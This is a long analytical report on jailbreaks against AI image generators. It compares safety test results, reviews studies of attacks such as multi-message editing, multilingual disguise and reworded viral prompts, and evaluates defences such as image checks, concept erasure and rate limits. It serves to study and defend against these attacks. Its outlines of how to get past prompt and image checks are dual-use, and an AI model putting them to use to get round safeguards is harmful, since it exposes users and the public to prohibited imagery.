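| Prompts | A search adapts them to the system | A fixed set |
| Access | Developer interface | OpenAI's full set of safeguards |
| Content | Female nudity | All sexual content in its policy |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash, then people | Automated |
| What counts | At least one violation in three images | One result per prompt |

The counting rule makes White Circle's rates look higher, but it can't explain why they rose while OpenAI's fell. Per image, and assuming the results are independent, White Circle's rate went from 1.1 to 2.7 per cent, and OpenAI's from 2.07 to 1.04 per cent.

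OpenAI's test was probably too small to detect such a rise. Flare's rate seems to be based on two violative images from 193 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.1 and 3.7 per cent. If the rate had risen from 1.1 to 2.7 per cent, a test of this size would have shown a significant difference only about one time in ten. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that Flare was as safe as its predecessor, and it does not contradict White Circle's finding.

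Chance could also have affected White Circle's result, though it is less likely to explain all of it. RISE's last 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts. If White Circle used the same number for Flare, about 39 of those prompts succeeded, compared with about 16 for GPT-Image-2. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the prompts were independent, but they came from only five strategies, and a single lucky discovery could account for many of the successes. When the researchers repeated RISE on their own test system, the success rate ranged from 3.7 to 5.6 per cent, so the best run was about 1.5 times as successful as the worst. A 2.4-fold increase for Flare would be well outside that range, but if the Flare figure were unchecked, the increase would be 1.5-fold, which is within it.

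The most important difference is probably how the prompts are chosen. OpenAI says it keeps training its safety reasoning model on feedback it has collected, which may help most with the kinds of prompts in its fixed test set. RISE searches for prompts that work on the particular system being tested. That makes it better at finding new weaknesses but makes two models harder to compare, because the search may have gone better on one of them.

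The success rate could also depend on how the model is accessed. White Circle sent its prompts through the developer interface (API), which lets other programs use an image model directly. In ChatGPT, the chat model might refuse such a prompt or reword it so that it no longer works. OpenAI describes its own test as covering the whole safety system.

In another audit, reported in AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), the ChatGPT app refused to make fake identity documents for minors, but the API fulfilled the same requests. AI or Not sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, and its press release concerns a different kind of picture, so it shows only that the app and the API can differ in what they refuse. Such a difference would make White Circle's rates higher for both models. It would explain the rise from one model to the other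 only if the API's protection had become weaker or Flare had relied more on the chat model.

Differences in judges and content categories could shift the results in either direction. White Circle's test would not count an image that its raters considered borderline, but that image might violate OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's category may also include sexual content without nudity, and Flare could have become safer on that content while becoming less safe on nudity.

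On present evidence, a determined person with a search program and API access probably had an easier time getting nudity from Flare than from GPT-Image-2. It is much less certain that the same was true in ChatGPT. White Circle is withholding its prompts and strategies from the public but says it coordinates with the affected companies, so OpenAI could check by running the successful prompts on both models, through both ChatGPT and the API, and having people grade all the images without knowing which model or access route produced them. If most of the prompts failed in ChatGPT, the access route would explain much of the disagreement. If they worked there too, OpenAI's fixed test set would have missed a weakness that ChatGPT users could reach.

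## Why can one short instruction be harder to block than an elaborate attack?

A company can easily block a single-instruction jailbreak once it knows the exact wording, but it is hard to block every similar instruction without also refusing the many harmless requests that look like it. Most elaborate attacks look less like ordinary use, so a company that can check for whatever makes them unusual can block them with fewer mistakes.

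Although a short instruction can be harder to block, the best elaborate attacks produced prohibited pictures more often than simple ones did in the experiments that come closest to a fair comparison.

### Which kind works more often?

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, made the most direct comparison. They tried five kinds of hand-written prompt and six automated attacks on Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model, with each of three image checks. An attack succeeded on a prompt if at least one of four pictures was prohibited and got past the check. These are the average success rates over the three checks:

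| Attack | Success within four pictures |
|---|---|
| Best automated attack | 86.6% |
| Second-best automated attack | 77.8% |
| Third-best automated attack | 73.3% |
| Best kind of hand-written prompt | 71.6% |
| The other four kinds of hand-written prompt | 45.5–53.6% |
| The other three automated attacks | 24.7–50.5% |

The paper reports averages up to ten percentage points lower for the hand-written prompts, but those averages don't match the results it lists for each check.

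The most effective attacks were automated, but four of the five hand-written kinds of attack did better than three of the six automated ones. Length didn't help much, since the hand-written kind that relied on extensive description of the scene had the lowest success rate of the five.

All three checks examine the picture, so the comparison shows little about how a prompt check would have handled the two kinds of text. Some of the hand-written prompts also asked for artistic subjects. A provider's policy may allow such pictures, so some of the successes may not be violations in practice.

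The researchers also tried the hand-written prompts on Gemini, Grok, OpenAI's Sora and Alibaba's Qwen, and report success rates of 49 to 74 per cent. They did not run an elaborate attack on these systems for comparison. They report making 150 attempts for each kind of prompt, but four of the 20 rates could not come from 150 attempts, so the counting must have been more complicated than they describe.

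Wang, Gao and colleagues found a much larger advantage for an elaborate attack in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (2025). Their method splits a forbidden request over several messages, so that the chatbot makes a harmless picture and then edits it into a prohibited one. They tested it on two OpenAI and two Google chatbots from 2023 and 2024, using 150 requests that all four had refused. On a random 50 of these, they compared it with five one-message tricks, such as role play and emotional appeals. Each trick succeeded on 0 to 14 per cent of the requests, depending on the chatbot, while step-by-step editing succeeded on 60 to 86 per cent.

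Part of the gap probably comes from extra attempts. The researchers prepared an average of about seven editing sequences per request, and a request probably counted as a success if any of them worked. Individual sequences in the full test succeeded 28 to 62 per cent of the time. But extra attempts can't explain the whole gap, because even if no two of the five tricks had worked on the same request, together they would have succeeded on at most 34 per cent of requests on any of the chatbots.

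The tricks were a poor stand-in for Mindgard's altered prompt, however. Each one added persuasion to a forbidden request that a prompt check could still recognise, whereas the altered prompt contained no such request. About four-fifths of the test cases also involved text slogans, which are quite different from pictures of violence.

In a third study, *PC²*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 requests for fake pictures of 36 real public figures in politically inflammatory scenes. ChatGPT refused all 240 when the researchers asked plainly. They then used a program to disguise the people and symbols and to spread each request over several languages. The disguised requests succeeded 86 per cent of the time with GPT-4o as the chat model, 76 per cent with GPT-5.1 and 68 per cent with GPT-5.

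The jump from 0 to 86 per cent compares plain requests for a forbidden picture, which aren't jailbreaks, with the new method, so it doesn't show that elaborate attacks work better than simple ones. The researchers also ran three earlier attacks on the 121 requests that involved an object or a gesture. The best of these succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, against 87.6 per cent for the new method. The earlier attacks were fairly elaborate too, and their main problem was that they tended to make the public figure unrecognisable. The study therefore shows that a disguise has to suit the kind of picture the attacker wants, but it provides little evidence about short jailbreaks.

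Two of these studies compare simple and elaborate attacks under the same safeguards, and the best elaborate attack succeeded most often in both. Neither included a short prompt that leaves the subject open. More importantly, both measured how often attacks work against existing safeguards, not how hard they are to block once a company knows about them. To measure that, researchers could give a developer examples of both kinds of attack and let it build a check for each that wrongly blocks no more than, say, one harmless request in 1,000. They would then count how many new variations of each attack got through.

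Until someone does this, the case for the claim rests on four arguments about what makes blocking difficult.

### What makes an attack recognisable

The first argument is that a short, ordinary sentence has none of the traces that elaborate attacks leave, such as strange text or an unusual series of messages.

This was clearly true of the machine-optimised attacks on language models that became well known in 2023. A program searched for a string of text that would make the model comply with a forbidden request, and the string often looked like gibberish. Researchers responded with perplexity filters, which block text that a language model rates as improbable. For a text of *n* words,

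perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first word, *p*₂ the probability it gives to the second word after the first, and so on. (Real filters use tokens, which are often parts of words.) If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

Suppose an ordinary 30-word request has a perplexity of 20. If an attacker adds 20 words of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity rises to about 180, and a filter can easily tell the two requests apart. If the attacker instead replaces one word with one that is 20 times less probable, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises only to about 22. A filter strict enough to block this request would also block harmless requests that contain an unusual name or a spelling mistake.

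Attackers have since found ways to avoid gibberish. The automated searches PromptTune and RISE use language models to write prompts, so these can read like normal English. OpenAI now also uses language models to assess what a request means. This helps against fluent attacks, but the check has little evidence to judge when a request doesn't name a forbidden subject.

Some elaborate attacks leave evidence that is hard for safeguards to use. In step-by-step editing, each message is about as short and ordinary as a single-instruction jailbreak, and only the whole conversation reveals the harmful goal. Wang and colleagues think their attack worked partly because the safeguards gave most weight to the latest message. When they spread 50 failed sequences over more messages, the success rate rose with the number of messages. The longer conversations contained more evidence of an attack, but the safeguards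 evidently didn't use it well. Developers can't simply treat long editing sessions as suspicious, because people often edit a picture several times for harmless reasons.

The political attack was easier to recognize, because few people write one request in several unrelated languages. A developer could check for this without bothering many users. ChatGPT still produced most of the pictures, since a recognizable pattern only helps if the developer has built a check for it.

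The altered prompt does leave a trace, because it refers to a photo that the user hasn't attached. Software can detect the missing attachment without interpreting the rest of the message. Users often forget attachments, so a missing one isn't grounds for suspicion, but it is a good reason to ask for the file, as OpenAI said it was trying to get ChatGPT to do. This check wouldn't help against a single-instruction jailbreak that doesn't depend on a missing file.

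The argument therefore holds for gibberish but only partly for other elaborate attacks. An attack is easy to recognise if it differs from harmless use, and its length is not a reliable sign of whether it does.

### The cost of false alarms

An attack that resembles harmless use is difficult to block because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose that an image generator receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that a prompt check catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones. If the attack looks ordinary, the check has to react to wording that harmless users also choose, so it might wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless requests, or about 10,000. If the attack is distinctive, the check might wrongly flag as few as 0.01 per cent, or about 100.

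| | Ordinary-looking attack | Distinctive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 9% | 90% |

The last row is the check's precision. With *H* harmful requests, *N* harmless ones, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*,

precision = *RH* / (*RH* + *FN*).

In the first column, the check blocks more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one, even though it correctly allows 99 per cent of harmless requests.

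This is the best of the four arguments, but its conclusion depends on invented numbers. The distinctive attack is easier to block in the example because the check for it is assumed to have a false-positive rate 100 times lower, and none of the three studies measured the real difference. The example also assumes that harmful requests are fairly common. If only 10 in a million were harmful, the check for the distinctive attack would block about 100 harmless requests to stop nine or ten harmful ones, and its precision would also fall to 9 per cent.

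Low precision also matters less when a false alarm does little harm. A company shouldn't close accounts based on a check whose alarms are wrong 10 times out of 11. But if ChatGPT only asks for a photo or an explanation of the request, a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds. For the altered prompt in particular, a company could refuse the original joke too without depriving anyone of a useful service. Low precision is a bigger obstacle to blocking short jailbreaks that resemble requests people really need to make.

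A defence can block harmless requests even when the attack has a distinctive feature to look for, such as a mixture of languages. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, which covered an earlier version of the political study, reports that a strict instruction to the system stopped every attack. The instruction targeted political subjects in general rather than mixed languages, and in some cases the system also refused every harmless political request in the test. A narrower fix, which translated each prompt into the language most closely linked to its political subject, still let 14 to 18 per cent of the attacks succeed.

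### Counting the variations

The third argument concerns blocklists, which ban particular words or sentences. Suppose that a prompt has 30 words and that an attacker could replace any of them with one of 20,000 other words. The number of ways to change one word is

30 × 20,000 = 600,000.

To change two words, the attacker first chooses one of (30 × 29)/2 = 435 pairs of positions, and then has 20,000 choices for each:

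435 × 20,000² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹,

or about 170 billion. Almost all of these variations would be nonsense, or would produce a harmless picture. But if only one in 10,000 worked, there would still be 60 working prompts with one changed word and about 17 million with two. A company that adds each reported prompt to a blocklist will never reach the end of them. Mindgard's experience after OpenAI's fix fits this.

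A large company could test all 600,000 one-word variations itself instead of waiting for reports. OpenAI says it generates 4 billion images a week, so one picture for each variation would take 0.015 per cent of a week's output, and ten pictures for each would take 0.15 per cent. Testing every two-word variation is impractical because a single picture for each would take more than 40 weeks of the company's entire output, so the company would need an automated search that concentrates on the most likely candidates.

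A 300-word prompt has ten times as many one-word variations as a 30-word prompt and about 100 times as many two-word variations, so the number of variations doesn't make short prompts harder to block. Blocklists are a bad defence against both short and long prompts.

Changing a word in an ordinary sentence usually produces another ordinary sentence, and any rule broad enough to cover all such sentences will also block harmless ones. These false alarms are the main reason the number of variations is a problem for the developer. One rule can cover the variations of a gibberish attack, because the text is still gibberish after a few words change and the same perplexity filter will block it.

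An image check avoids the counting problem because it is applied to the picture, whichever of the 170 billion prompts produced it. In Mindgard's case, this is the best reply to the claim, since severe injuries and nudity are usually visible. But OpenAI's own image check missed about one in six of the violative images that its prompt check had missed, so the reply is incomplete.

How well an image check works also depends on the subject of the picture. Choi and colleagues found that freely available image checks failed to recognise the fake political pictures. To catch a problematic picture of a politician holding a flag, a check has to identify the person and the flag and account for what makes the combination inflammatory. The researchers had designed their attack only to get past the prompt check, yet ChatGPT still showed them the pictures.

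### Copying a prompt and adapting it

Short prompts also take no skill to use and spread easily, as the photo joke did. Images 2.5 came with templates and a feature for "shared prompts", so a prompt that produces striking pictures might now reach other users without leaving the product.

But people can copy elaborate attacks too. Choi and colleagues wrote their attack as a 1,484-line program and released the source code. Running it takes much less expertise than designing it did. A long block of text is also no harder to paste than a short one. Attacks that take several messages are somewhat harder to pass on, because the chatbot may respond differently and the user then has to improvise.

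The gap in skill matters more after a company blocks the original. Somebody who copied a program may have no idea how to repair it, while somebody who copied a short prompt can change a word and see the result within a minute or so. Many people know a viral prompt and can try this, and only one of them has to find a wording that works and post it for the rest to use.

A prompt's popularity also helps the company. If thousands of people send nearly the same sentence, its engineers can notice the trend, run the sentence hundreds of times and measure how often it fails. They may never see an elaborate attack that one person uses in private. A short prompt is also easy to test because there are no earlier messages to reconstruct. According to Graphic Online, OpenAI's measures against this trend included encouraging the model not to draw anything in response to the prompt.

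A viral jailbreak is likely to reach more people than an elaborate one before the company responds, and users are more likely to find a way around the first fix. The advantage is less clear over a longer period, because the company gets plenty of examples to build a better check with.

### How much effort does it take to break a safeguard?

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much effort experts need to break safeguards, mostly on language models. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, each of which worked for many different harmful requests (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025).

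An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse on one system, while experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak for another system released six months later. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer.

This is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaks take much more effort and can defend against well-known ones. But some recent systems still failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10 per cent of the differences in robustness. The Institute attributes most of the variation to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences.

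In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. In February of that year, the Institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools become widely available, the hours experts need to break a system will be a less useful measure of its safety.

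According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,500 elaborate attacks on each of four leading models. The requests concerned weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It put the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok and more than $14,200 for the two models where it found none.

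Two companies had therefore learned to stop a wide range of published techniques, in every combination the testers tried. This supports the idea that developers can block elaborate attacks once they know about them. But FAR.AI built its attacks from techniques that developers could already have studied, so the results don't show whether the same two models would withstand a new, short, ordinary-looking instruction.

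These results apply only loosely to images. The Institute's report gives no figures for image generators, and none of the titles in its list of red-team posts up to November 2026 mentions them. The times in the report measure how long an expert needs to find one jailbreak that works for many chosen requests. Mindgard's altered prompt had an easier goal, because it let the system choose the picture and any image that broke the rules counted as a success.

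Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute suggests that a category of misuse may be easier to defend against when it has few harmless uses. A filter then has fewer harmless requests to block by mistake. By contrast, almost everyone who asks to restore an old photo has a harmless reason. Even if a company's safeguards on biological weapons take seven hours to break, its safeguards on images could take only minutes.

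## Which defences work better than blocking the wording?

Changing another word may get around a block on the reported wording, and Mindgard says it got around OpenAI's patch this way. Defences that don't depend on the wording, such as checking whether the user attached a photo or what the finished picture shows, are harder to get around. For the photo joke, the simplest good defence is to ask for the photo when none is attached. For short jailbreaks in general, checking the finished picture matters most, because the prompt may contain nothing objectionable.

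### Asking for the missing photo

OpenAI said it was working on getting ChatGPT to ask for a missing image, but the Indian Express report gives no figures on how well this works. The chat model has to detect that the message refers to an attachment, and ordinary software can check whether there is one. Changing another word in the prompt defeats this check only if it hides the reference to a photo.

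A developer can make the rule stricter by building it into the tools. If the chat model restores photos by calling an editing program, the developer can make that program require a file. The chat model might still call the program that draws pictures from scratch, so it would also need training to ask for the file first. Ahmed and colleagues' results with blank images suggest that such training helps, but even GPT-5 still sometimes described missing charts.

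If this defence makes a mistake, the user only gets an unnecessary question, perhaps because they meant a photo from earlier in the conversation. But the defence must also cover blank files, like the white image that Android Authority uploaded.

### Choosing a harmless subject

A chat model can also turn a risky request into a safe picture. This usually means giving users something other than what they asked for. But when a request names no subject, the model can choose a harmless one, such as a birthday party, without contradicting the request.

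To do this reliably, the chat model would write a full description of the picture, the prompt check would judge that description, and the image model would receive only the description. If the chat model chose a violent scene, the prompt check could then find the violence in the text. The image model should not receive the original message, because any hint in it could still influence the picture. DALL·E 3 worked roughly this way in 2023, when the chat model expanded vague requests. A developer could use the extra step only for vague requests, so that most users would not wait longer. Nobody has published a test of this defence on the altered prompt.

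Rewriting works less well when the user does have a subject in mind. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, had a language model rewrite harmless prompts that sounded risky, to see whether image generators would refuse fewer of them. These are the results for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT:

| Type of harmless prompt | Refused before rewriting | Refused after rewriting | Rewrites that kept the meaning |
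|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds sexual | 36.5% | 7.0% | 66.2% |
| Sounds illegal | 74.0% | 3.0% | 44.0% |

Refusals fell sharply, but more than half of the rewrites about illegal activities changed the meaning of the user's request. Users who are refused at least know that something went wrong, whereas a rewrite may give them the wrong picture without explanation.

Other methods steer the image model itself. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes a system that guides a flagged prompt towards a safe picture instead of refusing it. A false alarm therefore does less harm, and every harmless prompt in the test still produced an image. *PromptSafe* (2025) reports that its own method produced unsafe pictures in 2.36 per cent of cases, compared with 8.33 per cent for SafeGuider and 11.07 per cent for UCE, which edits the model. In both papers, the inventors tested their own method, so the ranking needs independent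 confirmation.

Whichever defence developers choose, they should measure how many policy-violating images reach users. Generating fewer of these images may hardly change the number users see, as with OpenAI's thinking mode.

### Filtering what the image model learns

Developers remove unsafe pictures from the training data, and OpenAI still does this for Images 2.5. The wording of a prompt would hardly matter if the model had never learned to draw graphic injuries. But filtering can't remove that ability completely if, as Friedrich and colleagues concluded, a model can combine safe pictures into unsafe ones.

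*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still produce explicit images even though its developers had trained it on filtered data, and that its ordinary pictures were worse than those of earlier versions. The researchers estimate that retraining Stable Diffusion would take more than 150,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is more than $300,000, which is a lot for a university but not for OpenAI. Newer models probably cost far more to train, and no company could retrain one for every reported prompt.

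Filters also remove harmless pictures, and they affect some groups more than others. When OpenAI prepared the data for DALL·E 3, it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow ones. The strict sexual filter had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women.

### Removing a concept from a finished model

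Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by altering a finished model so that it can no longer draw a particular thing. They call this concept erasure or unlearning. Two methods from 2024 do this in very different ways.

MACE starts from a phrase, such as the name of an object. Deleting the phrase's own effect isn't enough, because a language encoder spreads the meaning of each word over the words around it. Lu and colleagues showed that an image model could still draw a puppy after they had replaced the code for "puppy" with the code for the marker at the end of the prompt. MACE therefore begins by changing how the model reads the neighbouring words. It looks for new weights *W*′ that make this sum as small as possible:

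Σ ‖*W*′*f* − *Wg*‖² + λ Σ ‖*W*′*k* − *Wk*‖²

*W* stands for the original weights, which turn the code for a word into a signal that guides the picture. The code for a neighbouring word is *f* when the phrase is present and *g* when something generic replaces the phrase. Making the first part small stops neighbouring words from carrying the unwanted meaning. The second part penalises changes to the codes *k*, which belong to words that should keep working. The number λ sets the balance between removing and preserving.

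MACE then generates eight pictures of the concept, finds where it appears in each, and trains a small add-on to weaken the link between the phrase and that area. Finally, it merges the add-ons into one model, so it can remove up to 100 concepts.

*SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) changes how an image model handles pictures, so it doesn't depend on finding a particular phrase. An image model has some layers that connect the picture to the prompt and others that relate parts of the picture to each other. SafeGen changes only the second kind, training them on sample images so that the model no longer treats explicit pictures as possible realistic images. This suits the altered prompt better than MACE does, because that prompt contains no forbidden phrase to remove. However, SafeGen covers only sexual images, so Mindgard's violent pictures would need a separate version.

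Li and colleagues reported that SafeGen removed 99.4 per cent of sexual content. *SafeGuider* later tested it on several sets of adversarial prompts and found removal rates from about 59 to 92 per cent. That paper proposes a competing method, so its results call for some caution, but a defence often does worse on attacks its inventors didn't choose.

### Do the removed concepts come back?

Methods that remove a concept from an image model often fail when a prompt describes the concept instead of naming it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five such methods on more than 200 concepts. For objects, MACE succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time when the prompt named the object, but only 70.5 per cent when it gave a long description.

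The results for unsafe content need more care, because the unaltered model also misunderstood many descriptions and drew something harmless. The table shows how often automatic classifiers found unsafe content in pictures from the same version of Stable Diffusion before and after four of the methods:

| Model | Unsafe when the prompt named the concept | Unsafe when the prompt described it at length |
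|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.9% | 39.4% |
| After MACE | 18.6% | 34.5% |
| After ESD | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| After UCE | 37.6% | 33.3% |
| After CA | 40.5% | 34.0% |

MACE reduced unsafe pictures by 65 per cent for named concepts but by only 12 per cent for described ones. ESD reduced them by 26 per cent for described concepts but did more damage to harmless pictures. For safe subjects that look similar to unsafe ones, the unaltered model drew the right thing 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent after MACE and 48.0 per cent after ESD.

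Wei and colleagues also report that the altered models took two to ten times as long to generate a picture. This is surprising for MACE, which merges its changes into the existing model and should therefore add little computation. The delay may come partly from how the researchers ran the models, and a company could probably avoid much of it.

Removing a concept from a model might hold up better if researchers trained the removal on more varied wording. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that concepts including nudity were harder to recover after this kind of training than after removal based on one keyword. That is encouraging for defence against reworded prompts, though a prompt that hints at the concept without naming or describing it may still get through.

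### What else the model loses

Removing a concept from an image model can damage similar concepts or leave more specific versions of the target concept intact. In one example from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), removing "red car" affected the model's pictures of red buses, while removing "car" still left it able to draw a red car.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, compared 13 methods by removing four animals and castles from Stable Diffusion. They tested each altered model with prompts that named the removed concept, prompts that only implied it (such as a jockey at a racetrack for "horse"), and prompts for related concepts such as donkeys. No method averaged above 90 per cent on removing the named concept and above 80 per cent on preserving related ones. Five of the methods show the range:

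| Method | Named concept removed | Concept returned when only implied | Related concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |

Wang and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable because similar concepts share parts of the model. They derive a minimum for it:

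γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / *L*

The damage γ is the average change in the model's internal signals for other concepts. The overlap κ is the share of the removed concept's signals that other concepts also use, and ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the removed concept. Because *L* limits how quickly the chance of drawing something can change as the signals change, removing a concept thoroughly means moving its signals a certain distance, which also moves the signals of any concept that overlaps with it. If κ is above zero, no method can reduce both ε and γ to zero.

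The argument is plausible, but the formula treats the share of horse signals that overlap with other concepts as the share of other concepts' prompts that the removal affects. Horse signals can overlap heavily with those for donkeys and ponies even though most other prompts have nothing to do with horses. The formula also measures changes in internal signals, and those changes may be too small to spoil a picture.

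Much of the damage in the table is avoidable. SLD let fewer implied concepts return than STEREO and preserved over three times as many related ones, so STEREO's damage comes from a poor method as well as from the overlap.

Wang and colleagues didn't test harmful concepts. Nudity probably overlaps with swimwear, classical art and medical illustration, and graphic violence with surgery and news photography, so similar trade-offs seem likely. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods of removing nudity and found significant trade-offs between removal and picture quality. Both comparisons relied mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT.

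Concept removal is best suited to things a company never wants its model to draw. It is poorly suited to content that the policy allows in some contexts, such as a museum or a medical textbook, because the removal applies in every context.

### Checking the finished picture

Checking the generated image is well suited to catching altered prompts because the check classifies the image itself, regardless of what the user typed. Its main weakness is that it misses some images that violate policy.

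Better training data can reduce misses without causing more false alarms, as OpenAI found when it built a check for sexual images in DALL·E 3. OpenAI first labelled its training pictures by whether the prompt looked unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures, so it had to correct many labels by examining the pictures themselves. The check also missed small areas of sexual content in otherwise harmless pictures, so OpenAI made training examples by pasting part of one picture into another, and ran the check on three sections of each image.

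On 64 difficult pictures, recall rose from 1.6 to 78.1 per cent, or from one picture to 50. On a separate test set, the false-positive rate fell from 22.3 to 10.4 per cent while recall barely changed. These figures are old and cover only one kind of content, but they show that a developer can sometimes block fewer harmless pictures without missing more violations.

Borderline pictures remain hard to judge because the same wound could appear in a nursing manual, a war report or a picture made to shock. When Cheng and colleagues tested FLUX1.1 Pro, which relies on an image check, it refused 97.0 per cent of harmful prompts about violence, but also 86.5 per cent of harmless ones that sounded violent.

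Comparing the generated picture with the request could help, because a developer could then apply a stricter standard to graphic content that the user did not ask for. This would have little effect on honest users. A nurse who needs a picture of a wound will normally ask for one, and someone who asks to restore a photo does not need a picture of a murder. An attacker could respond by asking for the content openly and inventing a medical reason, but the prompt would then mention the forbidden subject, which the prompt check could assess.

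A system can also generate another picture after blocking the first. When DALL·E 3's check for sexual images was triggered, the system tried again and steered the new picture away from whatever had triggered the check. OpenAI reported that, with this method, prompts designed to produce unintended suggestive images did so only 0.7 per cent of the time.

The steering is essential, because retrying without it creates another chance for a violative picture to get past the image check. Suppose that half of a prompt's pictures are violative and the check misses 17.3 per cent of those. Without a retry, 8.7 per cent of requests result in a violative picture getting through. If the system automatically retries each blocked request once without steering, that rises to about 12.2 per cent.

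### Watching for surges

Companies can also use software to group requests with similar meanings and measure how quickly each group grows. If 20,000 people a day sent versions of the photo joke, the results would make up only 0.0035 per cent of ChatGPT's pictures, based on OpenAI's figure of 4 billion a week. But if that group had contained 50 requests a day the week before, the increase would be obvious.

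Most surges are harmless, so the company would then have to look at some of the pictures. If 3 per cent of them broke the company's rules, a random sample of 100 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that did. A rare altered version of the prompt is easier to miss. If only one request in 100 used it, and half of those produced a picture that broke the rules, a random sample of 100 from all the pictures would have only about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one.

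When use of a prompt surges, engineers should test small changes to it themselves, as well as sample what users received. The photo joke would have been a good candidate for testing because it was already producing strange and sexualised pictures.

### Limiting repeated attempts

A company could stop an account after, say, five blocked violative images. Whether this works depends on how many such images the checks catch. If they catch a share *R*, and each result is independent, the chance that at least one violative image gets through before the fifth block is

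1 − *R*⁵

| Share of violative images caught | Chance of a leak before the fifth block |
|---|---|
| 96.1% (OpenAI's average in instant mode) | 18% |
| 87.5% (OpenAI's average in thinking mode) | 49% |
| 82.7% (image check alone, when the prompt check has missed) | 61% |

The limit is worthwhile because without it a persistent user would almost certainly succeed eventually. But it protects least against prompts that the checks are bad at catching, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

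A daily limit is also much weaker than it looks. Even with 96.1 per cent recall, someone who used up the limit five days in a row would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak. Services should therefore review accounts that repeatedly reach the limit. People can open new accounts, but the time this takes discourages casual misuse.

People who work with borderline subjects are the most likely to reach the limit by mistake. A medical illustrator who had one in five harmless requests blocked would reach five blocks after 25 requests on average. A person should review such an account before the company suspends it. OpenAI describes using automated systems and human reviewers together in this way against biological misuse, but gives no results.

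### Testing a fix on prompts it wasn't built for

When a company receives a report, its engineers can write many variants of the prompt and see which also produce images that violate policy. They should use only some of these to build the fix and keep the rest for testing it. They also need harmless prompts that resemble the reported one and should still work, such as ordinary requests to restore an attached photo.

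In the following invented example, the engineers find 120 variants that work. They use 60 to develop a fix, hold back the other 60, and write 300 harmless near-twins:

| Fix | Reported prompt | Held-out variants stopped | Harmless near-twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported wording | Stopped | 4 of 60 (7%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| Refuse all requests to restore photos | Stopped | 57 of 60 (95%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
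| Train the checks on the 60 known variants | Stopped | 48 of 60 (80%) | 9 of 300 (3%) |

Training on the variants is the best of the three fixes, although 12 of the 60 still work. Blocking the wording barely helps against the held-out variants, and the near-twins show that refusing every restoration request would ruin a useful feature. All three fixes would look perfect if the engineers tested only the reported prompt.

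With 60 variants, the true success rate of that fix could reasonably be from 68 to 88 per cent. It could also be lower for prompts from outsiders, because the same engineers wrote both halves of the set. The engineers can make the test harder by holding back whole types of change, rather than a random half of the variants, and by asking someone outside the team to write some of the variants.

The company should repeat the test with every release, because retraining a model or replacing a check could undo an old fix. When OpenAI compares its new and old image models on the same prompts, it uses McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts whose result changed. At least six results must change, all in the same direction, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

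This explains why OpenAI's comparison could not show an improvement on sexual prompts. The rates are consistent with four leaked images from the old model and one from the better new model, so at most five results changed. A test set made up only of variants that worked before the fix would start with many more failures, so it would show much more clearly whether the fix helped.

### How much harmless use do the defences block?

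Cheng and colleagues built their test around harmless near-twins. They collected 4,600 prompts that sounded risky but were harmless, and turned a sample of them into harmful versions. They then compared how five image generators treated the two kinds:

| Image generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
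| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
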